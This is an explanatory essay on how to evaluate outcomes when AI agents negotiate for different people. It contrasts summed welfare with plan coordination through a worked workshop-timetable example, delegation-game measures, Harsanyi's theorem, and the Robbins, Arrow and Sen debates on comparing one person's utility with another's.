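# Judging coordination among AI agents that serve different people: summed welfare and the coordination of purposes

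## Agents with different principals, and two ways to judge their dealings

An AI agent is a software system that takes in information, decides what to do and does it with little supervision. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe such agents as market participants that search, negotiate, communicate and transact for human principals. Once many principals have agents, the agents encounter one another. For example, a buyer's agent may haggle with a seller's, two assistants may look for an hour that suits both their employers, and two driverless cars may head for the same road. What each principal gets then depends on what all the agents do, and the outcome is the combined result for all the principals.

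Developers comparing versions of an agent, firms that run marketplaces, and regulators all have to judge whether outcomes are good. They can use an aggregative criterion, which combines every principal's welfare into one score, usually a sum, and ranks outcomes by that score. Or they can use a non-aggregative criterion, which does not weigh one principal's gain against another's loss. The most important non-aggregative criterion here is how well the parties' own purposes and plans fit together. People who agree on every fact about a deal can still disagree about whether it is good if they use different kinds of criteria.

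### Where agents already act for different principals

The best-documented case is a small classified market that the AI company Anthropic ran in December 2025 for 69 of its San Francisco employees, described in *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, then posted listings, made offers and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods. The employees were volunteers and colleagues with $100 each to spend, a friendlier group than most markets would have. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices.

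*Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone already use AI negotiators at scale to reach binding contracts with suppliers. The supplier may still be a person. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), the IT company Cognizant's account of its own demonstration, says that agents that complete transactions for consumers are "not practical yet", partly because people do not trust them to negotiate binding prices.

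Researchers have simulated markets with agents on both sides, as in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect a vast economy of transacting agents to emerge without anyone planning it. The evidence for this forecast so far consists mostly of pilots, simulations and procurement tools.

### How delegates differ from a team

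Much of the engineering work on groups of agents concerns teams, such as several agents writing parts of one program for one principal. However they divide the work, the only measure of success is whether the program runs, perhaps with a deduction for time and cost. An evaluator doesn't need a theory of welfare to count it as a failure when two agents overwrite each other's files.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, from conflict, a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. It adds a third category, collusion, which is cooperation that outsiders would rather not happen. Whether agents share a goal matters for how they perform today as well as for how to judge them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) says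 that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy between them.

Agents can work together badly even when each serves its own principal faithfully. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates problems of control, where an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together. In its opening example, two driverless cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront if it has the road to itself. If both take the same road, congestion takes 3 points from each car on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Suppose that each passenger wants exactly what the car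 pursues, so that control is perfect. If the other car takes the autobahn, joining it scores 3 and the beachfront scores 2. If the other car takes the beachfront, the autobahn scores 6 and the beachfront 0. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and average 3 points, although they would have averaged 4 by taking different roads.

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish the highest average that any available outcome offers from the average if every party could have its favourite outcome at once. In the car example, these are 4 and 6. In a team with one goal they are equal, because everyone has the same favourite. Between delegates there is usually a gap, and better agents cannot close it, because it comes from what the principals want. Somebody will get less than they would like, and a judge needs either a view on who that may be or a reason for not having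 one.

### The shared workshop

Ana and Ben share a workshop, and each has an AI assistant. The assistants must settle the timetable. They can agree on one of four options, W, X, Y or Z, or fail to agree. The numbers are utilities invented for this example.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| X | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Z | 14 | -2 | 12 |

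A utility is a number that represents how a principal ranks outcomes, and gambles over them. Ana prefers Y to X, so Y has the higher number in her column. The gambles give meaning to the distances between the numbers. Ana's number for Y is exactly halfway between her numbers for X and Z, which means that she would be equally content with Y for certain and with a coin toss between X and Z. The same holds for Ben, whose 1 is halfway between 4 and -2. The unit and the zero are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Sourbut and colleagues note that two sets of utilities represent the same preferences exactly when multiplying one set by a positive number and adding a constant yields the other. The two 4s in the row for X therefore do not show that Ana and Ben care equally about X. That would be an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one principal's gain is larger than, smaller than or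 the same as another's, and the table alone does not support one.

The default outcome is what each principal gets if the agents reach no agreement. In the workshop, zero in both columns represents this outcome, so a positive number means "better than no deal" and a negative one means "worse". In Cognizant's demonstration, a buyer will pay at most $1,000 for a trip and a seller will take no less than $910. Any price strictly between those limits leaves both better off than no deal. If the buyer's maximum is below the seller's minimum, the program between the agents returns no agreement.

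A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one principal better off and none worse off. From no deal, the moves to W, X and Y all qualify, but the move to Z does not, because Ben drops below zero. From W, only the move to X qualifies, with Ana and Ben each gaining a point. Moving from W to Y would triple Ana's number but lower Ben's from 3 to 1.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. X, Y and Z are all efficient, because switching from one of them to any other outcome on the list makes Ana or Ben worse off. Gambling does not help either, since a coin toss between X and Z is worth 9 to Ana and 1 to Ben, the same as Y. W is not efficient, because X is a Pareto improvement on it. Calling an outcome efficient in this sense is weak praise, since Z is efficient even though Ben would rather have no timetable than Z.

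An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The two cars on the autobahn are in one. Finding the equilibria of the workshop requires knowing the rules of the bargaining as well as the table. Suppose that each assistant submits one timetable, and that a timetable takes effect only if both submit it. If both submit W, neither gains by switching alone, because a mismatch means no deal and a drop from 3 to 0. They can therefore be stuck at W even though both principals prefer X. If both submit Z, Ben's assistant does better by submitting anything else, so Z is not an equilibrium under these rules. The concept helps predict where agents may settle, but it doesn't show whether that outcome is good.

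To keep things simple, the example treats the utilities as known and each assistant as faithful to its own principal. Real agents know much less about what their principals want. In the book market, each participant ranked ten books after a short chat with Claude, and Anthropic found that the agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would get about half. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect some gap to persist between what people prefer and what their agents choose, because nobody can spell out their preferences over every possible choice. If Ana's assistant has misread her, the timetable may be bad for her by anyone's criterion. But even if both assistants understood their principals perfectly, the harder question of which timetable would be good would remain.

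### Two verdicts on the same table

Summed welfare is the total or average of the principals' utilities, and the last column of the table gives the total. By this measure Z is best, at 12, followed by Y, X, W and no deal. Averaging halves every score but keeps the order. Z ranks above Y because Ana gains 5 while Ben loses 3, a net gain of 2. This treats a point of Ana's as equal to a point of Ben's, and a different choice of unit for Ben could change the ranking. Z also leaves Ben at -2, so he would have done better with an assistant that refused to negotiate. The total gives no special weight to the default outcome, so a loss that takes Ben below it counts the same as any other loss of that size.

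Plan coordination is the state in which the parties' plans fit together and no mutually beneficial dealing has been overlooked. The economist Israel Kirzner proposed a standard of this kind for markets. In the workshop example, W falls short of this standard because Ana and Ben both prefer X and their assistants missed it. This verdict depends only on how Ana and Ben each rank the outcomes, not on how large their gains are or whose is larger.

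The same person has no objection to X or Y, since neither leaves room for a further change that both Ana and Ben would welcome. Preferring one to the other means judging that Ana's 5 points matter more than Ben's 3, or less, and the criterion provides no way to compare them. W fails the criterion and Y meets it, yet the objection to W supports moving only to X, because moving from W to Y would hurt Ben.

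Z is a harder case for this criterion. No alternative would please both Ana and Ben better, so Z passes the test for overlooked dealings. But the timetable requires Ben to accept something worse for him than walking away. If he is free to walk away, a plan by Ana that depends on Z will not fit with any plan Ben has reason to follow. How much the criterion protects him therefore depends on whether he can refuse, which the table does not record.

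Summing welfare gives a single winner, while the coordination view does not decide between at least X and Y. The coordination view does show directly whether the assistants missed an improvement that both principals would have accepted, which the sum shows only indirectly. For example, a dashboard that reports only total utility would show a gain of 2 for a move from W to X and a gain of 4 for a move from X to Z. It would not show that Ben gains one point in the first move and loses six in the second.

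*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which concerns agents that bargain for firms in supply chains, distinguishes an agent that creates value from one that transfers value to the other side and one that destroys value, either through delay or by accepting a deal that is irrational for its own side. An assistant that signed Z on Ben's behalf would have accepted a deal that was irrational for Ben, even though Z is the timetable with the highest total.

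## Summed welfare: how the score is built and why it is used

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the principals' utilities for an outcome into a single number. The rule can take almost any form. The economist Abram Bergson recommended leaving the form to each evaluator's ethical or political judgment, as John Harsanyi recounts in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a paper of 1955. The simplest form is summed welfare. As an average over n principals, the score for an outcome s is:

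w(s) = [u₁(s) + u₂(s) + … + uₙ(s)] / n

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, say that they mostly use the sum for simplicity. Sourbut and colleagues use the average and say that their concepts don't depend heavily on this choice. Having a number for every outcome also lets an evaluator say how far a result falls short of the best one and try to trace the shortfall to its causes.

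### Measuring the shortfall

Welfare regret is the best attainable welfare minus the welfare achieved. In the workshop the best attainable average is 6, at Z.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| W | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Z | 14 | -2 | 6 | 0 |

If the assistants settle on W, the regret is 3. Only one of those points is a gain that both Ana and Ben missed by not moving to X. The other two come from the further move from X to Z, in which Ana gains 10 and Ben loses 6. A high regret may therefore mean that the assistants negotiated badly, or that Ben's assistant protected him well.

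The price of anarchy compares the best attainable welfare with the welfare at the worst equilibrium. For the two cars that both head for the autobahn, these are 4 and 3. In the workshop, if a timetable again takes effect only when both assistants submit it, and neither assistant randomises, then W, X and Y are equilibria. W is the worst of them, so the figures are 6 and 3. The price of anarchy measures how badly self-interested agents could do under a set of rules, whereas regret applies to a result that has already happened. Both measures change if Ben's utilities are expressed in a different unit, though a version of the price of anarchy based on products of utilities does not.

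Madmon and Tennenholtz use summed welfare to argue that platforms should influence which agents people deploy. In one of their invented examples, two parties pick AI models to bargain over a contract. Each can use a good, costly model or a cheap one, and the second party can also use a tool that looks up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second party uses the tool, and each gets 3.90, for a total of 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, both still use cheap models, but the first party's payoff rises to 4.62 while the second's falls slightly to 3.85. The total rises to 8.47, the highest in the game.

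If both parties used good models and no tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23, and both would do better than in the original equilibrium. That outcome totals only 8.14, so it ranks below the ban by summed welfare. It is also unstable, since either party could gain by switching to the cheap model. The ban still has to be justified to the second party, and the higher total justifies it only to someone who already accepts that the first party's gain of 0.72 outweighs the second party's loss of 0.05.

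### Tracing regret to its causes

Sourbut and colleagues offer the most developed account of where principals' regret comes from. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent and leaves every decision to it. The agents' utilities may differ from their principals', so each combination of actions has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals. Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, describe how well the arrangement works.

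Individual alignment is the similarity between an agent's preferences and its principal's. Because the same preferences can be expressed in different units, Sourbut and colleagues centre each set of utilities and divide it by its magnitude, a measure of its overall size, before measuring the distance between the two. The alignment score falls as this distance grows, from 1 for identical preferences to 0 for opposite ones. In their full version of the driving example, the first passenger prefers the scenic beachfront but the car prefers the autobahn. That car's alignment is 1/3, and the other car's is 5/6. When both cars take the autobahn, the cars' utilities total 6 out of a possible 8, but the passengers' total only 5 out of 10. If the first car had shared its passenger's preferences, it would have left the autobahn to the other car, and the passengers' total would have been 10.

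Individual capability is the share of the available score range that an agent gets for itself, given what the others do. If an agent's worst possible response would score 0 and its best would score 10, a score of 9 gives it a capability of 0.9. Capability does not measure whether the agent wants the right things.

Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' preferences are. Sourbut and colleagues compare each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's total, giving more weight to agents whose utilities have a larger magnitude. The two cars score 1/3. Collective capability measures how far the agents raise welfare above what uncoordinated self-interest might leave them with. Suppose the cars have individual capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a collective capability of 0.5. Uncoordinated driving gives them a total of 6 and the best possible total is 8, so a collective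 capability of 0.5 secures them at least 7. The passengers may then fall short of their own best total by as little as 0.875 or as much as 4.5, because the cars can reach 7 in several ways and the passengers do not value those ways equally.

Any of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so a good score on one doesn't imply a good score on another. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, two perfectly faithful and individually faultless agents can lose almost all the available welfare. Near-perfect collective alignment doesn't guarantee a good result either. Sourbut and colleagues construct a family of games in which this alignment approaches 1 while the regret approaches the worst possible value.

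Their main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' regret. In words:

principals' regret ≤ misalignment + r × (individual mistakes + missed cooperation) + miscalibration

The misalignment term adds up how far each agent falls short of perfect individual alignment, giving more weight to agents whose principals' utilities are larger in magnitude. The individual mistakes term is the welfare the agents may lose by responding imperfectly to one another. The missed cooperation term is the gap between the agents' best outcome and their worst equilibrium, multiplied by their shortfall in collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. A separate result limits the gap between the best attainable welfare and the welfare if every party could have its favourite outcome at once. This gap shrinks to zero as collective alignment approaches 1.

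To see how welfare changes under this ceiling, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. For each setting, they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each, found the strategies that matched the chosen capabilities, and recorded the principals' average welfare. Welfare rose with every measure. Alignment made more difference than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to about a thousand outcomes, although the ceiling was further above the actual regret in the larger games. The results support the mathematics, but the games were all random tables of numbers and no trained AI system played them, so the results don't show which of the four problems matters most among real agents.

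To find that out, an evaluator would have to estimate the measures from observed behaviour. In a further test on 100 random games, alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. Judging capability requires comparing what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and an observer may never see the alternatives.

### Why faithful, capable agents can still miss the best total

Sourbut and colleagues prove that if every agent has exactly its principal's preferences, responds perfectly and cooperates perfectly, the outcome will be Pareto-efficient for the principals, but they do not prove that the principals' regret will be zero.

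Perfect cooperation, as they define it, means that the agents reach the highest possible total of their own utilities. No Pareto improvement for the principals can then remain, because it would also be one for their faithful agents and would raise the agents' total. But many outcomes may be efficient, and which of them has the highest total depends on the scale of each agent's utilities, which alignment does not determine.

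Suppose Ben's assistant works with Ben's numbers doubled. It still has the same preferences as Ben, because the unit is arbitrary. The assistants' total is now 9 for W, 12 for X, 11 for Y and 10 for Z, so they choose X. In the original table, the average for Ana and Ben under X is 4 and the regret is 2, although neither assistant has made a mistake.

The missing condition is calibration, which Sourbut and colleagues measure by dividing the magnitude of each principal's utilities by that of its agent's. If this ratio is the same for every pair, the agents' best total is also the principals' best total. Here the ratio is 1 for Ana and 1/2 for Ben, so the assistants give Ben's interests twice the weight that the evaluator does. In simulations with unequal ratios, principals could have regret even when the agents were perfectly aligned and had none.

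Miscalibration is judged against the evaluator's own set of weights, so it is not necessarily an error by the agents. Ben would be happy with the miscalibrated result, since it spares him Z. Sourbut and colleagues say the weights capture a notion of fairness but leave open where they come from. They might come from the principals' instructions or from the exchange rates between goods, and neither source is necessarily fair. An evaluator who reports the regret of principals has therefore already decided how much each principal counts.

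### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Early utilitarians recommended adding up people's happiness but gave little reason for adding rather than combining it in some other way, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out. Harsanyi tried to supply the reason in the 1950s. His aggregation theorem concerns an evaluator, such as the operator of a platform, who has to rank outcomes and gambles for a fixed group of people. It assumes that:

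- each principal ranks gambles by expected utility, meaning that the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities;
- the evaluator also ranks gambles by expected utility, using a scale of the evaluator's own;
- the evaluator respects unanimity, so that if every principal finds one option at least as good as another, so does the evaluator, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the evaluator.

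The workshop example shows how these assumptions lead to a sum. Ana and Ben are both indifferent between Y and a coin toss between X and Z, so an evaluator who respects unanimity must be indifferent too. Because the evaluator also uses expected utility, Y's score must be halfway between the scores for X and Z. If X gets 10 points and Z gets 0, Y must get 5, with no bonus for being a compromise.

The same reasoning applies to every gamble. Whenever two options have the same expected utility for Ana and the same expected utility for Ben, the evaluator must score them equally, so the score can depend only on those two numbers. Mixing two options in a lottery mixes Ana's number, Ben's number and the evaluator's score in the same proportions. The only kind of score that behaves in this way is a weighted sum:

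score = a × (Ana's utility) + b × (Ben's utility) + a constant

Both weights must be positive, because the evaluator has to welcome any change that helps one principal and leaves the other unaffected. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but later authors have proved the result in several other ways. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), an evaluator who violates unanimity only slightly must still use something close to a weighted sum.

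The theorem does not set the weights. Z ranks first if Ben's weight is less than 5/3 times Ana's, and X ranks first if it is more. At exactly 5/3, X, Y and Z tie. Someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's assumptions can therefore defend either X or Z as the best timetable. The theorem rules out only W and a strict preference for Y over both X and Z.

Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most weighted summation, not the equal weighting he seems to have claimed. One can write the result as an unweighted sum, but only by choosing each person's unit of utility to make it so, and that choice fixes the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights from further conditions. Greaves cites other work that derives them by requiring the evaluator to treat people anonymously. To apply such a requirement to Ana and Ben, one would need to know when a gain to her matches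 a gain to him, and so whether their utilities can be compared at all.

Some philosophers and economists also doubt the assumption that an evaluator should rank gambles by expected utility. Suppose only one person can have the workshop on Saturdays, and the evaluator considers it equally good for Ana or Ben to have it. An evaluator who ranks by expected utility must then be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving Ana the slot. Anyone who thinks the toss is fairer has to reject the assumption. Greaves also reports that believing that equality is intrinsically valuable gives grounds for rejecting unanimity over gambles. Anyone who thinks Y is strictly the best timetable because it is a compromise must dispute at least one of the assumptions.

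Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. The numbers in Harsanyi's sum represent preferences over gambles, and Sen and Weymark saw no reason to think that these numbers measure how well a person's life is going. Ana's 9 for Y, for example, may reflect her dislike of risk as well as how much Y would benefit her. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one. If she is right, the objection is only about what to call the numbers. Even so, an evaluator who calls the total "welfare" should be ready to explain that it is based on preferences over gambles.

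### When principals disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem deals with gambles whose odds everyone accepts, such as coin tosses, but principals often disagree about the odds. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90% and Ben thinks it is 10%. Each stakes half a unit of utility, so the total is 1. Their assistants arrange a bet that gives the total, minus 0.1 lost in arranging the bet, to Ana if it rains and to Ben if it stays dry.

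Ana expects 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from the bet, and Ben expects the same because he is equally confident of dry weather. Both prefer this to the 0.5 they each have now, so respect for unanimity requires the bet. But the winner will receive 0.9 and the loser nothing, so the total will fall from 1 to 0.9 whatever the weather. An evaluator who adds up their welfare with equal weights must therefore reject the bet under any forecast.

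One response is that this unanimity deserves no respect. Ana and Ben both want the bet only because they disagree, and their forecasts cannot both be accurate. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. Evaluators who follow them need their own beliefs about the facts, which may be hard to justify when the principals know more about their own affairs. Allowing for vaguer beliefs does not remove the problem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) studies people whose beliefs need not reduce to one set of probabilities, and finds unanimity harder to respect than earlier work had suggested.

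The other response keeps unanimity and gives up fixed weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two people with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. Suppose they want a policy that can't be changed to benefit one of them without harming the other, as each judges it beforehand. The machine must then use each person's own beliefs to work out how well an action serves that person, and give more weight over time to the person whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

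Suppose the machine starts by giving Ana and Ben equal priority. Ana gave rain a probability of 0.9 and Ben gave it 0.1, so after a rainy day the machine gives her interests nine times the weight of his, and after a dry day it does the reverse. If the choice of timetable can wait until after the first day, the machine picks Z if it has rained and X if it has stayed dry. Before the weather is known, Ana expects 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 4 = 13 from this arrangement, and Ben expects 0.1 × (-2) + 0.9 × 4 = 3.4. Choosing Y whatever the weather would give them only 9 and 1, so by their own estimates Y is no longer efficient once a deal can depend on the weather.

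The arrangement is in effect a bet on whose forecast is better. If it rains, Ben ends up at -2 with a machine that mostly serves Ana, although he agreed to this in advance. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) presents such a theorem as an extension of Harsanyi's form to people with different beliefs. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* explains that fixed weights suffice when the principals start with the same beliefs, and that otherwise the weights should change with the evidence. All three works concern a single machine acting for several people. Separate assistants could achieve the same result only through a contract that still binds them both once the weather is known.

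"Summed welfare" thus has two meanings when principals disagree. It can be the sum of what each principal expects at signing, which the costly weather bet raises by 0.62, from 1 to 1.62. It can also be the sum of what they eventually receive, which the bet lowers by 0.1. Agents that are good at finding such bets would look excellent by the first measure and wasteful by the second.

### When principals differ in patience

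Principals who agree about the facts may still value future rewards differently. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies one agent that maximises the summed welfare of such principals. In its example, Alice and Bob jointly run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at a one-time cost of $1 million each, after which each earns $6 million a year. Alice values a dollar a year from now at 2/3 of a dollar today, and Bob values it at 1/3. An agent serving only Alice would invest at once, while one serving only Bob would never invest.

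| Investment | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

These figures are in millions of dollars at present value and follow from Bahmani and colleagues' formula. The total is highest if the agent waits exactly two years, a plan that neither Alice nor Bob would choose alone.

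After two years the hotel is in the same condition as at the start, so an agent that recalculated the best total then would decide to wait another two years, and would keep postponing the investment forever. To carry out the plan, it has to remember how much time has passed. The original calculation gives each later year less weight, and the weight on Bob's welfare shrinks faster than the weight on Alice's. By the second year, a gain to her counts four times as much as an equal gain to him. In the long run, the agent follows the most patient principal and uses the others' preferences only to break ties.

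Finding the best plan is practical as long as the principals' discount factors, here 2/3 and 1/3, are not too close together. Bahmani and colleagues prove that the time needed then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Restricting the agent to rules without memory lowers the total welfare it can achieve and makes the best rule harder to find.

The two-year answer also depends on the choice of scale. A steady income of $1 million a year has a present value of $3 million to Alice but only $1.5 million to Bob, so the plain sum gives her more weight. If the evaluator rescales the figures so that a steady income counts equally for both, the highest total comes from waiting three years instead of two.

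## What adding up requires: comparing one principal's gains with another's

The unit of utility is arbitrary, so multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 5 changes the totals without changing any of his preferences.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Sum | Ben × 5 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| X | 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 24 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
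| Z | 14 | -2 | 12 | -10 | 4 |

With Ben's original numbers, Z has the highest total. With the new ones, X does, and Z drops to fourth. Adding a constant to Ben's numbers wouldn't change the ranking, because it would raise every total by the same amount. An evaluator who adds up utilities therefore needs to know how large Ana's gains are compared with Ben's, but not whether she is better off than he is.

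If a platform chose the timetable with the highest total, Ben's assistant could secure X by submitting larger numbers, and Ana's assistant could respond the same way. In *Welfarist Control Design*, a tutorial on collective choice for engineers of automated systems, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that people may misreport their preferences when the allocation depends on the report. Honest reporting would not solve this, because Ben's original numbers and the larger ones describe what he wants equally well.

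### Robbins's objection

The economist Lionel Robbins made the classic objection to such sums in the 1930s. Ben can tell whether he prefers X to Y, but nobody can observe his satisfaction and Ana's side by side, so no measurement can show that Ana gains more from moving from X to Y than Ben loses. Robbins thought the case for treating people's satisfactions as equal was ethical rather than scientific.

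Robbins (1932) still defends computing figures such as national income, as long as people understand what this involves, though he calls the assumptions behind them "essentially conventional". In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), he stresses how little practical difference his dispute with his fellow economist Roy Harrod made. According to an article in Mises Wire, a magazine of the Austrian school of economics, Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard went further and held that welfare economics should ban comparisons between people as unscientific. On that view, nobody can legitimately claim that a dollar gives a poor man more utility than it gives Jeff Bezos. The article points out that Robbins himself never called such comparisons meaningless.

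The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. His unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, which he takes from the economist Francis Edgeworth. If Ben would notice ten such steps between Y and X, and Ana only four, then moving from Y to X helps Ben more than it hurts Ana. With a further assumption about majority preferences, Ng derives the unweighted sum. A sceptic can reply that Ng simply assumes one noticeable step is equally valuable for everyone, which makes a person who perceives finer differences count for more.

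### Arrow's theorem and Sen's reply

An evaluator who accepts Robbins's objection might try to work from rankings alone. A theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 shows how little this allows. As Hall and colleagues explain, it concerns rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more outcomes and produce one overall ranking. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, and the overall ranking must be consistent, so that if X is above W and Y is above X, then Y is above W. No such rule meets all three of these conditions:

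- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the overall ranking puts it higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two outcomes depends only on how people rank those two.
- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose preferences prevail whatever the others want.

The workshop shows how the conditions conflict. Ana prefers Y to X and X to W, while Ben prefers X to W and W to Y. Suppose the rule puts Y above X, as Ana wants. Both prefer X to W, so unanimity puts X above W, and consistency then puts Y above W, even though Ben prefers W to Y. Independence means that Ana must also get her way on Y and W whenever she prefers Y and he prefers W, whatever either of them thinks of the other timetables. Similar steps with other sets of rankings extend her power to every pair and make her a dictator. If the rule had put X above Y, Ben would have become the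 dictator in the same way. Ranking X and Y equally doesn't help, because Y would still come out above W.

Amartya Sen replied that the evaluator in Arrow's theorem has too little information. More rules become possible once the evaluator can make some comparisons between people, such as "Ben is worse off than Ana" or "Ben gains more from this change than Ana does".

Knowing more about each person separately is not enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility. Suppose the evaluator knows the distances between Ana's utilities and the distances between Ben's, but cannot compare the two scales. When ranking X against Y, independence allows the evaluator to use only the numbers for those two outcomes, which are 4 and 9 for Ana, and 4 and 1 for Ben. Changing the unit and zero of each scale turns Ana's pair into 0 and 1, and Ben's into 1 and 0. Every disagreement between them can be rescaled this way,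 however large or small the stakes, so the evaluator knows only who prefers which outcome, and the impossibility still applies. To avoid it, the evaluator must be able to compare Ana's utilities with Ben's or give up one of the other conditions.

### What each kind of comparison permits

Hall and colleagues turn these results into a procedure for designers, starting from three axioms. The Pareto principle is the unanimity condition above. Independence is the same as before, but applies to people's utilities for the two outcomes instead of their rankings. Continuity means that tiny errors in the utilities cannot reverse a clear preference between two outcomes.

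Some familiar measures violate even the Pareto principle. A score based only on the gap between Ana and Ben would rank making no deal above Y, because they are equal without a deal, even though both prefer Y. Hall and colleagues show that the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, has this flaw.

With at least three outcomes, the three axioms together imply that an evaluator can rank them all by a single score calculated only from the individual utilities. An optional fourth axiom, anonymity, requires the ranking to stay the same if two people swap utilities. The axioms leave open the formula for the score, which depends on the comparisons between people that the evaluator considers meaningful. The table shows the options and their verdicts, taking the original workshop numbers at face value.

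| What the evaluator can compare | Permitted score | Best timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | The utility of the person in a fixed position, such as the worst off | X, if the position is the worst off |
| Each principal's own gains, but nothing between principals | One principal's utility alone | Z if that is Ana's, X if it is Ben's |
| Gains between principals, but not levels | A weighted sum | Z, with equal weights |
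| Both gains and levels between principals | The average, adjusted for inequality | Z or X, depending on the adjustment |

Under anonymity, an evaluator who can tell only who is worse off can rank timetables by the utility of either the worst-off person or the best-off person. Ranking by the best-off person would favour Z. To exclude the best-off rule, Hall and colleagues add a fairness condition. A transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one must never make things worse, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions or affect anyone else. Only the rule based on the worst-off person satisfies this condition.

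If no aspect of welfare can be compared between principals, the only permitted scores follow one person's preferences, and anonymity rules out even those. An evaluator can avoid this by relaxing independence so that the ranking can depend on a fixed benchmark, such as the outcome if there is no deal. This leads to the Nash product, which multiplies the principals' gains over that benchmark.

Summed welfare requires comparable gains. The weights in the sum are up to the evaluator, as they are in Harsanyi's theorem, unless anonymity makes them equal. An evaluator who can also compare levels has more freedom. One permitted score mixes the average utility with the lowest:

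score = (1 − γ) × average + γ × lowest

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the evaluator cares about the worst-off person. Z is the best timetable if γ is below 1/4, and X is the best if γ is above 1/4. At exactly 1/4, X, Y and Z all score 4. The axioms don't determine the value of γ.

Hall and colleagues apply the procedure to rooftop solar panels on a local grid that cannot carry all their power, so the operator must restrict some owners. If the owners have identical panels and face the same tariff, losing a unit of power plausibly harms each of them equally, and the operator can minimise the total loss. If the operator can tell only which owners are hit hardest, it can limit the worst loss instead. If the owners' sensitivities differ and are private, neither approach is justified, and they recommend the Nash product, with a complete shutdown as the benchmark.

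Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, note that wholesale energy markets often treat a unit of energy as comparable between participants because it has an economic value. They think this is hard to justify for households without detailed study of what energy is worth to each one. Hall and colleagues advise designers to publish the comparisons they assume along with the rule they choose. By that standard, anyone who publishes the total utility that a group of AI agents achieved should also explain why a point for one principal equals a point for another.

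### Rescaling everyone to the same range

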